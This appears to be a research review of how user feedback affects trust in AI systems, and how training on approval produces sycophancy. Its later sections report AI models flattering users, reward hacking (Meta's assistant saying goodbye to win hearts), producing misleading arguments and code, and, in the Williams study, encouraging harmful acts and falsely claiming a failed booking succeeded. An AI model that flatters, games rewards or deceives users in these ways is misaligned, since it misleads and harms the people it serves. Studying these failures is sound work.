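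### Choosing words for a text classifier

The other two experiments in the 2026 manuscript used text instead of faces. A simple classifier predicted whether a passage came from a history textbook or a computer-science textbook, and listed the five words that contributed most to its decision. To give people something to correct, the researchers had altered the classifier to treat "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" as signs of history. It was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds of 15 passages.

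One group believed it was doing quality control for the researchers. A second corrected the predicted subject and rated the five words, and a third also chose its own list of the most relevant words. The second and third groups believed the system would learn from their feedback, though it didn't. People can reasonably disagree about which five words best show what a passage is about, even though the passage has a definite source.

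Feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment. The first had 144 crowdworkers (p = 0.431 for trust) and the second had 94 students (p = 0.226).

However, everyone's opinion of the system changed over time, even though its accuracy was constant in all three experiments. In both text experiments, people thought the classifier was improving, including those who had no reason to think it was learning. In the photograph experiment, people in all four groups thought the detector was getting worse.

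For the crowdworkers, this drift was much larger than any effect of feedback and accounted for about 17% of the variation in their accuracy estimates, compared with about 5% for the students. The crowdworkers had all read the passages in the same order, while the researchers varied the order for the students, so part of the crowdworkers' larger rise may have come from easier or more persuasive passages near the end. The two groups also differed in other ways. In either case, users could say that a model has improved even if it hasn't changed, so developers who ask users whether retraining helped would need an A/B test to learn anything from the answer.

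### Do people mind correcting errors but like shaping a system?

Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the difference between faces and text to the kind of feedback users give. When an output is plainly wrong, users feel that they are correcting the system's mistakes, which should reduce their trust. When the right output is a matter of opinion, they feel that they are bringing the system closer to their own way of thinking, which should not reduce trust and might increase it.

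Studies of recommenders fit this account. The manuscript cites a research-paper recommender in which people who could adjust its weights found the same recommendations more relevant. In the LIMEADE study, most users of the paper recommender also trusted the version with term ratings more, but that version included explanations too. By contrast, Honeycutt and colleagues cite work by Iuzzolino and others in which people who gave a learning system correct answers came to distrust it.

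But the new experiments are a poor test of the explanation. Feedback had no significant effect on trust in the photograph experiment, so there is no difference in trust between the tasks to explain. Shaping the list of words did not raise trust either. People in the text experiments who corrected the predicted subject were also correcting errors of fact, but they did not trust the classifier significantly less than the quality-control group. They could make each correction with one click, which suggests that the effort of a correction may matter more than whether it has a right answer.

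Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge several of their work's limits. None of the systems used anyone's feedback. Participants had to give feedback, whereas most real users can choose whether to, and those who do may already have strong views. The researchers also never varied subjectivity on its own. The photograph and text tasks also differed in material and number of items, and only the text system gave anything like an explanation. A better test would keep the passages and the classifier the same and vary only whether people corrected facts or expressed opinions.

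The explanation also doesn't fit Dietvorst's results well. Honeycutt and colleagues count that work among the studies with more subjective outputs, but each forecast could be checked against a student's actual test score. The participants just couldn't see that score when they made their adjustments. Similarly, a caseworker who disagrees with a fraud score can't see at a glance whether it is right, as she could with a box around a dog. We therefore shouldn't assume that the 2020 result applies to every task with a right answer.

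### A task with right answers where feedback raised trust

In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues tested feedback and explanations together in two experiments. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email with the help of a classifier that predicted whether each message was about hockey or baseball. This is an easy question with a right answer, and over 90% of participants' answers were correct.

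Every participant reviewed 20 messages. Half saw the three words that had most influenced each prediction, as an explanation. Independently of whether they saw explanations, a third of participants gave the model no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected its label, and a third told it which three words it should have used. The researchers said that the model would learn from the feedback after the last message, then asked about trust without showing any new predictions.

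The first experiment, with 178 people in the analysis, used a weak model with 76.5% accuracy on test data. The model got 5 of the 20 messages wrong. Both kinds of feedback raised trust compared with no feedback (F(2,172) = 4.27, p = 0.015). This is the opposite of the 2020 result for the face detector, though the errors were obvious in both tasks.

Yet the people who supplied words thought the model was less accurate than the people who gave no feedback thought it was. The two teams' results therefore agree on perceived accuracy, at least for the more laborious kind of feedback. They disagree on trust, which may be partly because the teams asked different questions. Honeycutt and colleagues asked how reliably the system performed. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people would trust the model to sort their boss's messages, and a person who expects it to learn from her corrections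 can say yes even if it is doing badly now. About 76% of the people who supplied words expected the model to do better on the next set of messages, compared with 47% of those who gave no feedback.

That expectation was reasonable for people who had given feedback. When the researchers later applied each participant's feedback to the weak model, its accuracy rose from 76.5% to an average of 83.6% with corrected labels and 86.2% with words. The expectation was less reasonable for people who had given no feedback, because the model had received no information about its mistakes. Just over half of them still thought the model would now get right a message it had previously got wrong, and some wrote that it would learn from its mistakes.

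Different expectations can't fully explain the disagreement. Some participants in the 2020 experiment saw the detector improve from 70% to 90% after their supposed corrections, and Honeycutt and colleagues found no sign that the improvement protected their trust. Redrawing boxes may also have been more tedious than correcting labels, and participants did it for 90 photographs instead of 20 messages.

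### Explanations that users can't answer

Explanations lowered trust in the weak model and made people more frustrated. The highlighted words were often poor reasons for the prediction, so people could see flaws in the model that they could not see from its labels alone. Giving feedback reduced the frustration, so the group that saw explanations but could not respond had the worst experience. Smith-Renner and colleagues recommend that developers of similar systems provide explanations together with a way to give feedback.

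The results don't establish the researchers' prediction that people are annoyed because they can see a flaw and can't fix it. If that were the cause, explanations should have done more harm to people who couldn't give feedback than to people who could. The harm was about the same in both groups, and there was no significant interaction between explanation and feedback for frustration or trust. In their written comments, people mostly complained about the quality of the model. An explanation that exposes a weak model may lower trust for a good reason. A feedback button then makes people happier, but the model doesn't improve until someone retrains it.

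The second experiment, with 180 people, used a model that had 94.4% accuracy on test data and got 2 of the 20 messages wrong. Neither feedback nor explanations alone had a clear effect on trust, but their combination did (F(2,174) = 5.69, p = 0.004). People who had to supply words without seeing an explanation trusted the model less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanation. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that users may not want to give detailed feedback if they don't understand why the system needs it or how best to help. The model also had little room to improve. The words people supplied raised its accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, and corrected labels by 0.7.

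The same request for feedback can therefore have opposite effects as a model improves. Early on, when caseworkers see many bad scores, they may be relieved to have a way to correct them. Once most scores are good, a compulsory form asking for three reasons may annoy them and make the tool look worse than it is.

### When feedback seems to disappear

In the research on voice, people trusted a leader less if the leader ignored their input. Users can have a similar experience with software. Honeycutt and colleagues cite work by Stumpf and others (2008) in which people who felt their feedback had made no meaningful difference became more frustrated than if they had never had the option to give it. Users may also expect larger and faster changes than the model can deliver.

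A feedback loop makes this hard to avoid. Suppose a caseworker marks a score as wrong on Monday. The developers retrain the model once a month on thousands of corrections, and others may outweigh hers. On Tuesday she sees the same mistake on a similar claim, and she can't know that her correction hasn't been ignored. If the next version does behave differently, she may not connect the change with her correction, and she may dislike the change if it breaks habits she formed around the old version.

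The 2020 experiment offers limited evidence on whether seeing a system improve increases trust in it. People who saw the detector improve were more confident that it had correctly used their corrections than people who saw constant accuracy, but they did not trust it significantly more. People who saw it get worse were not significantly less confident than either group. They had made the most corrections in the last round, just before the questionnaire, and Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that remembering this work may have convinced them that the system was using their corrections.

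In *Steering Recommendations and Visualising Its Impact*, Ooge, Dereu and Verbert (2023) tried showing users the effect of their input. Their system recommended maths exercises to pupils aged 12 to 17, based on an estimate of each pupil's level. After every two exercises, one group could move a slider to ask for easier or harder ones. A second group had the slider and a chart showing how their answers and slider choice had changed the estimate. A third group had neither. The analysis covered 71 pupils.

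On a single seven-point question about trust, pupils who had only the slider gave the same average rating as those without it. Pupils who also saw the chart rated their trust 0.78 points higher than either of the other groups and found the recommendations more transparent. They were also enthusiastic about the slider, so people can like a control without trusting the system behind it.

The groups were small, with 22 to 25 pupils each, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find an increase and can't detect a decrease. No group saw a chart without a slider, so the chart may have raised trust by explaining how the system estimated a pupil's level, whether or not the pupil could influence the estimate. The line went up for most pupils, and Ooge and colleagues think this may be why pupils saw the platform as more benevolent.

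A developer of the claims tool could similarly show each caseworker how far her corrections had moved the scores. That might well raise her trust in the tool, and could do so even if her corrections had been wrong.

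## Why can trust rise while correctness falls?

A chart that raises a caseworker's trust in the claims tool doesn't make its scores more accurate. This becomes a bigger problem when developers train the system on users' approval. Approval depends on correctness only when users can and do check the answer. Otherwise they judge by what they can see, such as how confident, fluent and long the answer is, and whether it agrees with what they already think. Training on approval rewards these features too, and can favour them over correctness. Even a careful user is badly placed to grade the reply to a question she asked because she didn't know the answer.

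### Two systems and a popularity contest

Suppose a team compares two versions of an assistant. One always sounds confident and is right 70% of the time. The other hedges and is right 85% of the time. When users don't check, they approve of 90% of the confident system's answers and 60% of the hedging system's, whether or not the answers are right. When they do check, they approve of 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones from either system. If they check 30% of answers, the approval rates are

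confident: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10) = 0.828

hedging: 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × (0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10) = 0.654

A team that picks the more popular version will release the one that makes twice as many mistakes. A larger A/B test wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same two approval rates more precisely.

| Share of answers that users check | Approval of the confident system | Approval of the hedging system |
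|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 30% | 82.8% | 65.4% |
| 71.4% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 78.0% |

The hedging system wins only if users check more than about 71% of answers. More generally, let c be the share of answers that users check, u the approval rate of unchecked answers, and a the system's accuracy. Then

approval = (1 − c)u + c(0.1 + 0.8a)

When c is 0.3, an extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.24 points of approval, while an extra point of unchecked approval adds 0.7. Developers who train on approval therefore gain almost three times as much approval from a point of persuasiveness as from a point of accuracy.

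The result also depends on how much more confident one system sounds than the other. If users approved of 85% of the hedging system's unchecked answers, it would get more approval than the confident system once users checked about 29% of answers. The example assumes that users check both systems equally often, but they may be more likely to check an answer that sounds unsure. They would then catch fewer of the confident system's mistakes.

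### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers have studied agreement more closely than the other features that can win approval. Agreeing with or flattering the user is sycophantic only when it makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse, so a model that agrees that Paris is the capital of France is not being sycophantic. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, or endorsing a claim, a preference or a user's view of themselves when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance.

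One way to test for sycophancy is to ask the same question with and without a wrong opinion attached, and see whether the answer moves towards the opinion. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A user's tentative suggestion of a wrong answer reduced accuracy by up to 27%. When the researchers challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. These models are now several generations old, so the figures describe the problem as it was in 2023.

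A model that changes its answer when challenged may just be unstable, and might change it after any follow-up question. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that challenging a model's answers can't separate sycophancy from a general lack of robustness. They also found that none of the studies they reviewed had measured how people perceive sycophantic answers.

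An assistant can also flatter a user without agreeing with any factual claim. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user's statement but still endorses what they did. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call this social sycophancy. It is harder to measure than factual agreement because there is usually no answer to look up.

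### What people reward when they compare answers

Developers often train reward models on people's choices between two answers to the same request. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 such pairs from a public Anthropic dataset and had GPT-4 label how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It was right about 71% of the time on pairs it hadn't seen, roughly as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

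Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed its chances by more than about six percentage points. Because people favored both agreement and truth, the effect of training on their choices would depend on which was easier to increase.

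A study at Meta by Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a weaker preference for agreement than this might suggest. They used a language model to grade how much answers in three datasets endorsed the user's claims. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer did in 35.5% of pairs and less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements from five countries.

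Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. For valid factual claims, the gap was above 14 points in both the Anthropic and the Chatbot Arena data. But when users made invalid claims about morality or their relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in the Anthropic data and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Voters on a public website may pick the answer they like, while annotators whose task draws attention to values may judge differently. The study didn't train models on these datasets, so it doesn't show how much sycophancy such gaps would produce.

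These averages mix easy questions with hard ones. Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty with 266 common misconceptions. For each, they prepared a persuasive reply that agreed with the user, a correction without an explanation, and a correction that explained why the user was wrong. The reward model Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the unexplained correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

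Crowdworkers also chose between the agreeing reply and the explained correction. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They couldn't look anything up, and they were judging someone else's misconception, so they had no belief of their own to protect. The result fits the approval argument well, because people made worse choices where checking was harder. The test was severe, though, because the researchers had selected each agreeing reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, and an ordinary sycophantic answer would be less convincing.

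### Explanations that persuade without informing

The explained corrections did much better than the bare ones, which shows that explanation can help people accept a correct answer, but it can help a wrong answer just as well. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people's estimates came closer to its accuracy. Hedging is therefore useful if it appears on the answers that are likely to be wrong. The hedging system in the worked example doesn't get this benefit because users approve of its right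 and wrong unchecked answers at the same rate.

Explanations can also mislead people about how a model works. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) developed a method for generating misleading explanations of opaque models. In a study with domain experts, they showed that these explanations could lead people to trust a problematic model.

An explanation can match a model's outputs closely and still hide its biases. Suppose a fraud model gives high scores to claimants from one neighbourhood, where people also open new bank accounts more often. An explanation based on new bank accounts would correctly predict most of the model's scores. A caseworker who would object to scoring people by neighbourhood might accept this explanation, and the better it fitted the scores, the less reason she would have to doubt it. Lakkaraju and Bastani produced misleading explanations on purpose,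 but a team could produce similar ones unintentionally by keeping whichever explanations caseworkers liked best.

### How people rate flattering advice

Cheng and colleagues measured how flattering advice affects people and how much they trust it. They first tested 11 leading models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average.

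Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute of this kind and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat with a model that took one of these positions.

After the live chat, people whose behaviour the model had endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for the imagined disputes. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

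Yet people rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, by 6% to 8% for competence and 6% to 9% for integrity, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A developer who measured satisfaction, trust or intention to return would have preferred the sycophantic version.

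In one of the experiments, researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its replies influenced their judgement just as much. A survey of how much users trust an assistant may therefore be a poor measure of how much it influences them.

The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference in trust came from liking endorsement and how much from resenting criticism. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. The claim that flattery distorted people's judgement is better supported for the imagined disputes, where the forum had reached a verdict, although that verdict is only a community's opinion.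 People also gave their ratings immediately, before they could learn whether the advice had lost them a friend.

### Does training on approval make answers less correct?

People can prefer a wrong answer to a right one, but this doesn't show that training on their approval produces more wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a model to score well on a reward model. The study used two tasks with right answers. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which was correct if it passed every test in a large set.

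The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes per program. All earned more for correct judgements. The last column of the table covers only items the model got wrong both before and after training.

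| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built from judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the students wrote. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people much less often.

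Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast serious doubt on the results for questions. In *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, they examined the code and found major bugs. The reward model was never given the passage that the question was about, so it could reward a plausible argument but had no way to check whether it was correct. The training also cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. They re-ran only the experiment based on Chatbot Arena votes, and after correcting the problems they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

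Because of those bugs, the question experiments resemble the top row of the worked example's table, where nobody checks anything. They may show what happens when a judge has no access to the facts, but they are poor evidence about a judge who has the passage and too little time to read it. The programming experiment is more useful because its reward depended partly on correctness. But that reward came from an automatic stand-in for a hurried programmer, not from people. There were also only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

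Sharma and colleagues got mixed results from a real reward model. They generated up to 32 answers to each question and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. This reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, though selecting with a version of the reward model prompted to value truthfulness produced less sycophantic answers. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. So optimising for approval can raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the method and on the answers the model starts with.

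### Training for a warmer manner

The worked example assumes that developers can change a system's tone without affecting its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this assumption in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations (1,617 replies, according to their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*) to sound warmer, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each model with its original version on questions with right answers.

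The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points for plain questions, lower than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

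Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which scored 8.6 points lower on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference in error rates. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the harm. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

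The researchers had expected this because people often soften the truth to seem kind, and a model trained on human writing may learn the two habits together. If so, developers who reward warmth because users like it could make a model less accurate without ever rewarding a wrong answer. Standard tests might miss the drop in accuracy, since these warm models passed them.

This training did not use users' approval, though. The researchers confirmed that people found the new replies warmer, but did not confirm that people would prefer them. Their study supports one step of the approval argument, that a pleasing manner leads to more mistakes. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support another, that flattery increases trust. None of these experiments retrained a live assistant on its own users' reactions, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

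### When approval follows correctness

The worked example covers a single point in time, but people who keep using a system learn about it. Suppose someone asks the confident assistant ten questions a day and checks three of the answers. She will catch and reject at least one wrong answer on about 61% of days, compared with 35% with the hedging assistant. After a few weeks she would probably stop approving 90% of the answers she hasn't checked. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people's trust in a model depended on both the accuracy researchers claimed for it and the accuracy people observed. The effect of the claim could change once people had seen how the model performed.

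Persuasiveness has its largest advantage early on, which is also when a short A/B test measures it. Experience reduces that advantage only if users discover the mistakes. A programmer finds out within minutes that a suggested line of code crashes. Someone who asks whether a mole looks dangerous may not find out for years, and someone who asks whether she was right to cut off her sister may never find out.

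Distrust can also lead users to wrong decisions, and the worked example shows how often. Suppose every question has a yes or no answer, and users act on the answers they approve of and do the opposite of the ones they reject. If they check 30% of answers, users of the confident system make the right decision 73% of the time, and users of the hedging system only 67%. The hedging system is right more often, but its users reject so many of its right answers that they do worse. If the hedging system kept its accuracy and sounded as confident as the other one, its users would be right 82% of the time.

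Developers of an accurate system therefore have good reason to want users to trust it, but they can't tell from approval figures whether their system is accurate. Giving the hedging system a confident tone raises its approval by 21 points, from 65.4% to 86.4%, while raising the confident system's accuracy from 70% to 85% raises its approval by less than 4 points.

Most of this problem disappears when the user's taste is the standard. If a listener likes a recommended song, the recommendation was good, and a system that becomes more popular with her has probably improved. The remaining risks also arise in news feeds, where people can regret what they clicked on or come to like what the feed keeps showing them. Personal advice has to meet more than the user's taste, even though only she can say whether it felt helpful. If she asks about a quarrel, for example, the other person can't give feedback,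 and she may have asked because she suspected that her own view was one-sided.

Users may approve a model's output because it looks plausible or because they have found it to be correct, depending on when they rate it. If a caseworker rates a fraud score when it appears on her screen, she reports whether it looks plausible, and a model trained on her ratings will learn to produce scores that look plausible. If she rates it after investigating the claim, her rating depends mostly on what she found.

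## What happened when chat assistants were trained on users' reactions?

Two companies have described training a live chat assistant on its own users' reactions. Meta compared versions of an assistant that differed only in how strongly their training rewarded heart reactions. OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, withdrew it within days, and explained why.

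### Hearts as a reward

Meta AI users can press and hold a message to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* how Meta trained its assistant to earn more of these hearts. They argue that paid annotators, who follow guidelines written by researchers, may not want what ordinary users want.

1. The team chose a signal. They checked how well first-day reactions predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. If the share of messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The figure for a thumbs-up was 5%, and a thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds.
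2. They collected a million examples from real conversations, 100,000 of them with hearts. Users add a heart to only about 0.1% of messages, so it takes roughly 100 million messages to yield that many. All the other examples counted as negative, although most people don't add a heart even to an answer they like.
3. They trained a reward model to predict hearts. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scores the first higher about 85% of the time.
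4. They used its score to train the assistant, alongside one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both based on expert annotators' judgements. The assistant wrote four answers to each prompt, and the training favoured the one that scored best.

The first step doesn't show that hearts make people stay, because someone who likes the assistant will probably both add hearts and come back. The second step may also have a problem, because reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same request, but a heart applies to a single answer. To test whether this mattered, Han and colleagues discarded one answer from each pair in a public dataset. A reward model trained on the remaining answers was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs.

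The team trained three versions of the assistant. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in all of them, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The team then randomly assigned users to the three versions in an A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Hearts weighted 0 | Hearts weighted 0.1 | Hearts weighted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live heart reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
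| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average score from the helpfulness model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means only about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 37% for that increase and from about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase. Han and colleagues calculated these intervals as if every message were independent, but one user can add many hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

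In their introduction, Han and colleagues report up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". But the version that earned 28% more hearts lost 16% of its helpfulness score. That percentage is hard to interpret because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary, and only differences between scores have a meaning. Developers train this kind of reward model so that, when two answers' scores differ by d, annotators would prefer the higher-scoring one with probability

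1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If Meta did not rescale the scores, the drop of 0.25, from 1.53 to 1.28, means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the most heavily trained version's about 56% of the time. For the version with a weight of 0.1, they would prefer the baseline's answer about 52% of the time. The loss was modest, and most of it came with the higher weight.

Both versions trained on hearts also broke the safety rules slightly more often. Users rarely add a heart when an assistant refuses a request, so the heart model gave low scores even to justified refusals. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

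### "Bye! Sending Love!"

People often add a heart as they leave a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The heart model learned this connection, and training with it taught the assistant to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye when a user typed gibberish. The version with a weight of 0.1 answered one greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

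Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. People say goodbye and leave a heart when they are satisfied, but a model does not make them satisfied by saying goodbye.

The heart model nevertheless predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant that Meta had A/B tested, the model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live hearts. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the score, together with other checks, to decide whether a new version is fit for release. None of the ten versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation could weaken once developers train an assistant to raise the score. In the later A/B test, the score rose by 18% and 33%, while live hearts rose by 9.7% and 28% respectively. The score overestimated both gains, but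 its predictions fall within the confidence intervals.

The goodbyes show that a model can predict hearts accurately and still be a poor guide to quality. Han and colleagues found that the heart model was bad at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The trained versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where quality depends in large part on the user's taste. The study shows that an assistant can become more popular with users while becoming less helpful by annotators' standards. It did not measure factual accuracy, so it does not show whether more of the assistant's answers were wrong.

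### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

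OpenAI trains its assistants with several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the training data and the memory feature, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations.

In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made the problem worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

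Two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary reward is 0.80 for a frank answer and 0.60 for a flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.50 for the frank answer and 0.90 for the flattering one.

| Training set-up | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs reward added, with a weight of 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
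| Another change, worth 0.05 to flattery | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Both changes | 1.01 − 0.01 = 1.00 | 1.01 |

With both changes, the frank answer falls 0.01 behind the flattering one, and training begins to favour flattery. (The numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

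The A/B test was a weak safeguard. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, so a good result could mean only that the training had worked.

OpenAI's account is also weak evidence about how much the thumbs reward contributed. The company did not report training the same update without that reward, and it gave no measurements of sycophancy before and after. In its shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it shapes its models, so the April update may only have changed how much they counted.

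OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It planned to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback, and to let users choose between several default personalities. It did not promise in either post to stop training on users' ratings.

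Complaints about flattery continued after the rollback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users had tested the assistant by proposing ideas they knew were bad, or had compared its answers with those of other assistants. Others wanted affirming replies, especially people who were isolated or coping with trauma. The sample came from a search for words related to flattery, so it can't show how common the problem was or whether the rollback reduced it.

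### Targeting the users who are easiest to influence

An assistant could also learn to flatter only the people who reward flattery. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They trained the assistant on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle.

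They built four kinds of conversation:

- Users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. The assistant learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. They could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
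- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned to leave out the risks.
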